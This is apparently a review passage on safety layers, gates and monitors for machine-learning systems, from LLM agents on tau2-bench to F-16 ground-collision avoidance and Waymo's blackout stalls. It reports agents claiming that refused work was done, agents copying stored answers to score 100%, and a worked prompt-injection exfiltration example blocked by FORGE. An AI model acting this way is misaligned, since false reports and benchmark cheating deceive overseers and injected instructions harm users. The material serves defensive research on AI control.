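The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts machine learning systems by how much authority people keep. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 the person and system work as a team, and at Level 3 the system acts much more independently. The second issue of the agency's concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. The paper replaces part of the usual software evidence with "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the data, the training process and the model's behaviour on new cases.

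ASTM F3269 instead puts run-time assurance around a complex aircraft function, so that developers must prove the safety of a monitor and a backup. Hobbs and colleagues see this as a near-term path to certification because the primary controller no longer has to meet safety standards that don't suit it, though they add that developers still need some confidence in that controller. The monitor and backup are ordinary safety software, with the same hidden faults and need for thousands of failure-free demands as any other.

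## Experiments with gates around language-model agents

The experiments in this section use far fewer than the thousands of representative demands that the reliability formulas require. Researchers typically run an agent through a few dozen simulated tasks with and without a gate and compare the results. These comparisons are enough to address some questions the proofs leave open, such as how often an agent attempts something forbidden and whether it can still finish the task after the gate blocks an action.

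### An airline database that accepts forbidden changes

Several of the experiments use tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a customer simulated by another language model. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a company's database. In the airline version, some tools check little more than whether a request is well formed. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket against the policy, the tool cancels it and reports no error. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the correct final state.

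*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. The model succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen no sign of a problem.

The researchers then put four gates between the agent and the tools. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database, changes nothing, and doesn't use a language model.

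- The cancellation gate refuses to cancel a ticket unless it qualifies under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
- The baggage gate refuses changes that misprice bags or remove them against the policy.
- The passenger gate refuses any change to the number of passengers on a booking.
- The reading gate refuses changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked at in the current session.

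After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. With the gates, it succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain over runs without gates is 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, with the success rate rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 13 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, up from 4 without gates.

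Although the layer can only refuse actions, it increased the number of finished tasks in these experiments, because a forbidden change often ruined a task that the agent could otherwise have completed. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 out of 16 runs, while agents without them managed at most 1 in 16. The lie doesn't affect the cancellation gate because the gate looks up the facts in the database.

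Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Two negative controls support this explanation. The first is the retail version of tau2-bench, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden changes, so gates add little. Over eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 out of 64 runs without gates to 37 with them, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. The second is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls generally produce an error message. A gate there refused nothing in 200 test entries, and success stayed about the same (52.5% without it and 51.0% with it).

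There is less evidence that the gates help a stronger model. With the gates, gpt-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody repeated the experiment. This model also attempted changes that the gates refused, in 43 of the 250 runs. In three of the tasks where the gates refused changes, the results got worse.

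Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they had used to choose the set of four gates. When they repeated the test, they ran the same tasks again. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have helped as much. Some of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each refusal.

### Right 161 times out of 161, and right twice out of 42

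The researchers also audited individual refusals, counting a refusal as correct if the benchmark's own solution avoids the refused change. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth, for basic-economy tickets, which was not in the main experiment. The last column gives the change in success, in percentage points, when they removed that row's gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Effect of removing the gate |
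|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Reading | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The baggage gate blocked 20 permitted changes for every forbidden one it blocked. Like the cancellation gate, it is deterministic, but its code contains a systematic fault or a misreading of the policy. This problem was not visible in the overall rise from 29.6% to 42.0%.

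The cancellation gate's impressive record covers only the cancellations it refused, so it doesn't show whether the gate allowed any forbidden ones. The 161 refusals also don't amount to 161 independent tests, because they come from repeated runs of the same tasks.

All nine of the passenger gate's refusals were correct, yet the success rate rose by four points when the researchers removed the gate. That difference could easily be noise, but a correct refusal can also leave the agent stuck. In one task, the agent failed all five runs because it kept triggering a gate instead of finding a permitted plan.

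### When the check itself fails

Reddy and colleagues built their gates to fail open. If a gate's own code produces an error, the software records it and lets the agent's call through, so that bugs in the gates don't cause additional false blocks.

Letting a tool call proceed when its gate crashes makes sense in an experiment that measures completed tasks, but it weakens the guarantee. The gates stop a forbidden cancellation only if their code runs without error. If a booking had an empty date field and the cancellation gate crashed while comparing dates, the airline's tool would cancel the ticket. The researchers don't report how many such errors occurred, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations a fail-closed version would have stopped or how many extra false blocks it would have caused.

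Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, gives some idea of what a stricter design can cost. Im ran 2,160 episodes of the airline and retail tasks with two OpenAI models and compared four conditions. One had no gates. In the other three, a language model checked each proposed change to the database, with different consequences if it objected:

- The software recorded the objection and made the change anyway.
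- The agent could revise its proposal up to twice, and the last version went through even if the checker still objected.
- The agent had the same chances to revise, but the software blocked the change if the checker still objected, and ended the episode.

Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes. The strictest condition didn't reduce this significantly for either model in either domain. The smaller model came closest to a significant reduction on airline tasks, where 11 paired runs had a forbidden change only without gates and 4 had one only with them. In retail, the larger model's decisions about whether to change the database went from right to wrong in 17 paired runs and from wrong to right in 4. After a correction for the number of tests, neither difference was statistically significant.

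Im then read the traces of some failed episodes. The checker saw only a digest of the latest 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters, and the digest shrank to 8 messages when it grew too long. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a record. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that the status was unconfirmed, and the software blocked it. About 59% of retail records exceeded the 800-character limit, compared with 27.5% of airline records.

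A fail-closed layer should refuse an action when evidence is missing, but here the layer itself had discarded the evidence. Im confirmed the fault in two episodes but didn't repair the checker and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the retail result the fault explains.

These findings don't contradict the gains Reddy and colleagues measured on the airline tasks. Reddy's gates applied fixed rules to the database itself, while Im's used a model to judge an incomplete summary.

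Failing open can also do damage in the software that measures performance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated computer code and another repeatedly rewrote the rater's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The rater then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software filled in a score of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the experts' scores clustered near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. A person later found the mistake.

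### Testing a gate without the agent

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) tests a design that runs the language model in one process and the software that carries out actions in another, with a validator between them. The validator applies fixed rules to most proposed actions. It passes less clear cases to a trained classifier and then, within a budget, to a language model. The test bypasses the agent and sends harmful tool calls straight to the validator, as if an attacker already controlled the agent completely.

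The validator blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in its default setting, letting about three through, and blocked all 280 in its strictest setting. This is a good test of Anderson's assumption that the controlled program may be hostile, because the result can't depend on the agent behaving well. But a block rate means little without the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that the validator blocks. Fokou reports no false blocks in the default setting, but the strictest setting needs its own false-block rate.

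The test involved no agent, so it can't measure how many tasks an agent would complete or what an agent would try after a refusal. Ray's argument about logs of ungated runs also applies here, since a fixed list of calls doesn't change when the validator blocks one. The 98.9% is a share of the attacks in Fokou's collection, and real attackers may choose different ones.

### Showing, instructing and refusing

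In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) asked whether an agent with accurate information needs a gate at all. They simulated projects in which an agent carries out steps such as collecting requirements, choosing a supplier and placing an order. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished work again. The agent must do each step once, when the user asks for it and the steps it depends on are complete. It must not repeat a step unless the user clearly orders a repeat. The whole project counts as failed if the agent makes a single mistake.

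Some agents had only the conversation, while others also saw an accurate checklist or received an instruction each turn, for example that a step was already done. The strongest form of help added a gate that refused cancelled, blocked or already completed steps. Each figure in the table is the share of 128 ten-step projects completed without a mistake. Both models are open models in the Qwen family.

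| Help given | Larger model | Larger model, reasoning before each turn | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist helped surprisingly little. In one example, the larger model was shown that a step was marked as done and carried it out again. With the gate, success hardly depended on which model was used, partly because of the design. A program that attempted everything the user mentioned would score 99% behind the same gate, so the 98% mostly measures whether the gate's record is correct.

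The gate's advantage over instructions also depends on the scoring method. The main method counts a step as repeated if the agent quotes the step's completion code while declining to do the step. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases, the larger model's results with the gate no longer differed significantly from its results with instructions.

Most of the mistakes that remained with the gate were omissions, as the theorems about enforceability would suggest. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of them, none of which a stricter gate would have prevented. In 35, the gate's record wrongly showed a step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to carry out, and in 16 it tried but used a wrong code or order number.

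Deliberately corrupting the gate's record, with an average of about two wrong entries per project, reduced success from 98% to 41%. The gate also relied on a language model to identify which step each request referred to. The model was almost always right with the original wording. When another model reworded the requests, the first model was right 97.6% of the time, or about one mistake per 44-turn project, and success fell from 100% to 78%.

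An agent can also mislead the user after a refusal. In 70 of the 86 cases where the gate refused an action by the smaller model, the agent's reply read as if the work had been done. In the transfer example, the company would believe it had paid a supplier when the gate had stopped the payment. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports (0 of 89) without changing the success rate.

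In a version with real software tools, when the user asked for a step that wasn't ready, the smaller model carried out all the steps that had to come first and then the requested one. This was more than the user had asked for, but the gate allowed every call because each was in the right order. A stricter gate that allowed only the requested step raised success from 88% to 96%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the same approach on tau2-bench's airline tasks. A gate raised the larger model's success from 39% to 54%. Reddy and colleagues found a similar gain with a different model and different code. Showing the agent the relevant record, without refusing anything, raised success to 52%, so most of the gain in completed tasks may come from better information. The advantage of a gate is that it enforces the rule even when the agent ignores the information.

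The smaller model gained nothing from the airline gate, because only 3.5% of its episodes contained a violation that the gate could catch. Enforcement hurt performance on another benchmark, PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when it is time to act on an earlier intention. A gate that enforced a model's judgement about this blocked around 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The smaller model scored 55% with that gate and 63% with only the conversation.

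### What the rules can express and who writes them

Three of the four airline gates need only the proposed call and the current database. The reading gate also needs a list of the records the agent has already opened. Many rules depend on more of the history than that.

AgentSpec and Progent, two systems from 2025, let developers write rules for an agent's tool calls. As Im describes them, an AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, while Progent defines which tool calls an agent may make. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that both systems judge calls one at a time and can't enforce rules about what happened several steps earlier. In their example, which involves software for a self-driving car, an agent estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to find moving objects without first running the required check on it. Each call is allowed by itself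 and the final output has the right format, but if the estimate is wrong, the car may treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

VIGIL checks each new tool call against the whole record of the run. On 152 labelled runs, it detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 15.8 points higher than that of the best competing system. However, Li and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and its advantage came from the multi-step violations it was built to find. VIGIL also relies on every relevant action appearing in the record as a tool call, so it can't check what happens inside a script that an agent runs.

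FORGE, the system in Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which events could have influenced which others. Its rules are in Datalog, a logical language originally developed for databases. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. FORGE handles this as follows:

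1. The agent reads the document, which FORGE's records mark as untrusted.
2. The agent follows the hidden instruction and opens an internal file, which the records mark as sensitive.
3. The agent proposes an e-mail to an outside address. It saw both files before writing the e-mail, so the e-mail inherits both marks.
4. A rule forbids sending anything outside the company that carries both marks, and FORGE blocks the e-mail.

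FORGE can block the e-mail without detecting that the instruction was malicious. But it can't determine which of the files influenced the e-mail, because that happened inside the language model, so it would also block a harmless message about the time of a meeting if the agent had read both files first. Bhattarai and Vu's labels have the same drawback.

Whoever deploys FORGE chooses whether it denies actions that no rule mentions (default deny). An explicit prohibition always overrides a permission. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material agents read. They report that it stopped attacks about as well as information-flow control, which tracks labels on data, and let agents complete substantially more tasks. Their guarantee depends on the marks being accurate and the policy expressing what the user wants.

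FORGE can translate rules from ordinary language, and VIGIL also starts from written specifications. This saves labour, but the translation can introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The project plans that Zhang and colleagues used were much easier. Their models extracted the dependencies between steps with at least 99.5% accuracy, although the smaller model got one kind of later revision right only 68% of the time. A company could ask an expert to review the translated rules, but this is much less practical for 400 rules than for 4.

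A fixed list of prohibitions may also work well with one model and badly with another. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) found that the same eight prohibitions caught between 6% and 75% of violations, depending on which of eight models was tested. The paper also derives an upper limit on what such a list can catch, assuming that each prohibition covers one pattern of behaviour. The limit applies only to lists of prohibitions, not to default deny.

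### Language models as judges

Some policies can't be reduced to facts in a database, so a company may want a language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Im's study also tested such judges by giving them transcripts of finished episodes. A judge based on gpt-4.1-mini gave the same verdict both times it was run in 98.2% of episodes, but its verdict agreed with the benchmark's database comparison in only 56.2%. Like the baggage gate, the judge was highly repeatable but often wrong.

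Two people labelled 120 of the episodes and identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge approved all 11, even when it was given the policy. A stronger model, gpt-5.6 Sol, approved six of them without the policy and none with it, but with the policy it also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered entirely correct. This resembles moving the threshold in Ray's analysis.

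A simple rule caught all 11 and rejected only two of the correct episodes. It checked that the database had changed if the task called for a change, and had stayed the same if not. The benchmark specifies whether each task calls for a change. A company would have to specify this in advance for each type of request, which is feasible for cancellations but difficult for open-ended work.

Wahi recommends keeping the language-model judge but putting deterministic checks above it. In Wahi's system, the judge reviews each proposed change to another model's instructions, but a change that fails the deterministic checks is rejected even if the judge approves it. Over about 50 rounds, the system's automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed both the deterministic checks and the judge and then made performance worse, in one case reducing a success rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.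 The system caught these six only because it measured performance again after each change.

Wahi lists eleven ways the evaluations failed and marks three as having no deterministic remedy. One is a judge that gets priorities wrong. For example, an agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal in a contract, but the judge failed the agent for not also flagging a stray semicolon. Another is a judge that rejects a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference answer. Detecting either error requires understanding what the text means, which is why the system needed a judge. Wahi's checks govern changes to instructions rather than payments or bookings. Wahi's report describes one person's experience with a single family of models, without a comparison group.

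### From benchmark scores to rates in use

A company can't use benchmarks to estimate how many violations a gate will prevent each year, because benchmark designers choose tasks that tempt agents to break rules. In Im's experiment, agents without gates made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail episodes, probably because the airline tasks include many more requests that the agent should refuse. Reddy and colleagues got a gain of 30 points instead of 12.4 when they counted only eight tasks where the violations their gates address are common. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, checkable rules and tasks that provoke violations, but didn't find one.

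Agents can also score well without doing the task. Wahi's agents scored 100% on 47 contract-review cases when they could search the computer's files, because they found stored copies of the answers. Without file access, they scored 68.1%. One case revealed the cheating because its reference answer was wrong, and no agent could have produced that answer without copying it. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

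Benchmarks measure how refusals affect task completion, and the results vary. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on an earlier version of tau2-bench in which the layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Reddy and colleagues' gates, by contrast, raised the number of completed tasks. The 5% figure comes from a single study, and working out how much the layer contributed to it would require the same agents' results without the layer. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest certainty rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

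Some harm comes from actions that every gate in these experiments would allow. When Zhang and colleagues put their gate around the larger model, the share of airline episodes with a wrong change to the database fell from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrong changes broke a rule that the gate enforced. In Im's data, the two annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The simple rule that caught all 11 forbidden changes missed 29 of these episodes. In 25 of the 29, the task did call for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

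Even the count of violations depends on how people interpret the policy. Im's two annotators initially agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of the 120 episodes. After they met, settled on a common criterion and judged the episodes again, they agreed in 74%.

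## Trials and service records on aircraft and cars

Unlike the gates in those benchmarks, a few safety layers on aircraft and cars have had to work in whatever conditions arise in ordinary use. The best-documented success is a system that protects fighter pilots who are about to fly into the ground.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is run-time assurance with a human pilot as the primary controller. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground after passing out, losing orientation or concentrating too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes in its description, *Auto GCAS*.

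The system combines precise navigation data, a digital map of the terrain and a model of what the aircraft can do. When it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The first requirement is why the system must stay inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed, as described earlier. The second concerns nuisance activations, which are pull-ups that the pilot didn't need. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept taking over during normal attacks.

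The system waits so long because a larger margin would make it interrupt dives the pilot intended. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 1,000 feet during a 5g pull-up, not counting the time it takes to roll upright. Each extra second of margin would raise the trigger height by nearly 480 feet. With three extra seconds, the system would interrupt any such dive at about 2,400 feet, even if the pilot meant to end it at 1,500.

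Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out while turning at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of the descent, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds. Lockheed Martin adds that the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

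This case is strong evidence because the alternatives had visibly failed. Warnings and radio calls are useless to an unconscious pilot.

### Counting saves

Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, the highest published count. Neither organisation dates its figure. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, but gives no newer count.

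The system can protect only the aircraft that carry it. In an Air Force Reserve Command account, a squadron commander says an automatic pull-up could have prevented a 2001 crash that killed a test pilot and a photographer, but their jet didn't have one. Lockheed Martin says the system operates on more than 600 Block 40/50 F-16s, with older Block 30 aircraft due to receive it in 2020. The system also can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its terrain map. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that in 2016 the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

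Twelve saves don't give a success rate, because neither organisation reports how many times the system should have acted. If equipped aircraft would otherwise have crashed 12 times, the system's record is perfect, but if the number was 24, it failed half the time. Even 12 successes without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 22% of the cases where it should act. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Showing that from service records alone would take about 150 such cases without a failure.

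The count may also be too high. An activation counts as a save if investigators conclude that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That was clear in May 2016, but a distracted pilot might have looked up a second later and avoided the crash without the system.

A comparison with earlier crash rates avoids some of these problems. DefenceTalk reproduces an Air Force figure of 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, or about 2.6 crashes a year. If Lockheed Martin's 12 saves cover roughly five years, they come to 2.4 a year. The similarity suggests that the system prevents a large share of these crashes, but fleet size and the type of flying had changed. It would be better to compare crashes per flight hour for aircraft with and without the system over the same years.

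### A neural network that steers on the ground

Boeing's TaxiNet is a less familiar kind of untrusted controller than an F-16 pilot. This experimental neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, so that a controller can steer. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail. In some of them, the aircraft left the runway completely. Retraining the network on what they had found removed several of these failures, but a search like this can't show that none remain.

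A team led by Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, put run-time assurance around the network instead. The work belonged to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up GPS velocity readings to estimate the distance from the centreline.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line in camera images with conventional edge detection.
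- The inertial monitor works out the position from measured accelerations.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data.

The team generated software from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness. The software selects the most trustworthy position estimate and then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The designers wanted to avoid unnecessary halts because an aircraft stopped on a runway endangers the next one landing. They included the confidence monitor so that the aircraft could resume after a temporary intervention.

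To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily, so the results show that the design can work, but not how reliable it is. Both demonstrations also tested the same kind of fault, lighting that the network hadn't been trained for.

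The result depended on measurements that don't come from the network. GPS and inertial sensors work the same way at any time of day, but their position estimates drift because each builds on the previous one. After a minute, a sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s puts the GPS monitor 3 m off, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the inertial monitor 18 m off. The design therefore uses the vision monitor to reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor takes its starting point from one of the other two. If glare hides the painted line, both the network and the vision monitor may fail, and the errors in the other two monitors keep growing.

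Cofer also raises the problem that engineers may not be able to define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network they guard. They can on a runway, because the centreline is at a known position, but a car has no similar reference for where the next pedestrian will be.

Other teams have since tested related systems outdoors. Ancel et al. (2024) tested run-time assurance on small drones, running it independently of an unverified autopilot. Boeing tested automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on requirements for safety-related AI. Boeing (2025) expects pilots to monitor automatic taxiing constantly, as they do an autopilot in flight. Having an attentive pilot on board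 makes a trial safer, but it also makes it harder to tell how well the automatic layer would perform alone.

### When a controller comes to depend on its layer

The pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, suggested that a controller trained behind a safety layer may be dangerous without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this on a much larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each contributes.

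They trained 880 agents by reinforcement learning on three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking a spacecraft in three dimensions. They varied the learning algorithm, the type of layer and how the agent learned about interventions. For each combination, they trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested each finished agent 100 times with the layer and 100 times without it.

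The table gives the success rate of one algorithm, PPO, when used with a safety layer that simulates the backup's path before deciding whether to intervene. In half the rows, the agent lost reward whenever the layer intervened during training.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Tested with the layer | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
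| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the layer. Within a single row, the random starting point determined which of the ten agents became dependent. A developer who tests one agent from one starting point could therefore conclude either that agents become dependent or that they don't. Penalties made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it, a weaker result than the clean separation in Phan and colleagues' experiment.

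The figures also show that a layer can't complete the task for the agent. In 3D docking without penalties, half the attempts failed with the layer switched on. The layer limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target but doesn't steer it there. It also permits some crashes as the task defines them. At 20 m, where docking begins, it allows about 0.24 m/s, and the task counts anything above 0.2 m/s as a crash.

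Agents trained without any layer, but penalised for breaking the safety rules, were consistently among the best when tested without one. Training this way is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If training has to happen on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining the layer with penalties. They also found that agents learned best with a switch that intervenes only at the last moment, probably because it lets them explore more. Filters that make gentle, early corrections restrict what the agent can learn from.

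They tried to reproduce published studies in their field and found that some had given the safe method easier starting positions or more careful tuning than its rival. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

Designers can also make a controller depend on its safety layer deliberately. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since waiting saves communication. With a safety layer, the average interval was 0.385 seconds for a pendulum and 0.281 for a quadrotor drone. Without the layer and its penalties, the intervals fell to 0.266 and 0.222 seconds, and the drone also strayed much further from its target state. The controller can wait longer because the layer will intervene when needed. In one variant of the pendulum task, however, the layer overrode the controller on 80.6%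 of steps, so the conventional backup was doing most of the balancing, and an operator who saw only that the pendulum stayed up would have wrongly credited the trained controller.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area.

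Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the car then waits until someone replies. This is a fail-closed design in which a person judges whether crossing is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the confirmations as a precaution that dates from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

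The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At around 5 p.m. they began sending far more requests than usual, and replies slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

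Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. On the same day, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

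SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a city hearing in March 2026. It counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, not cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

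### A hazard that belongs to the fleet

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Each car did roughly what its designers intended. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, could reasonably include the claim that a car unsure about a dark junction should stop and ask. That claim holds only if an answer arrives quickly, which depends on what all the other cars are doing.

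This assumption can fail abruptly. Suppose 800 cars share a team that can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, the team receives about 13 requests a minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose a blackout triples that rate, so each car asks after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 40 requests would arrive each minute, twice what the team can answer. The queue grows until 400 cars are stopped and blocking the road, and the other 400 send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then waits 20 minutes for an answer. If only one car were using the team during the blackout, it would get its answer at once.

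This resembles the shared failures that make redundant valves fail together. The cars operated independently in ordinary traffic, but the blackout affected all of them at once, and they all had the same fallback. The blackout also cut power at Waymo's own buildings, which led the company to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

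Stopping also protects some people while endangering others. A stationary car is a safe state for its passengers and for anyone crossing in front of it, but not for a patient in an ambulance blocked behind it.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check from every car in the region at once. If the cars sometimes misjudge dark junctions and remote staff used to catch those mistakes, more of them will now go uncaught. Waymo hasn't published how often remote staff answered "no", which would show how useful the confirmations were.

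The regulators' responses show how dividing oversight between two authorities can leave a fleet hazard unaddressed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe on the road, while the CPUC concentrates on passengers. Both said they were looking into the blackout (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). When Waymo later asked the CPUC to approve an expansion, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage. The CPUC's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions. They then approved the expansion and ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*,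 2026).

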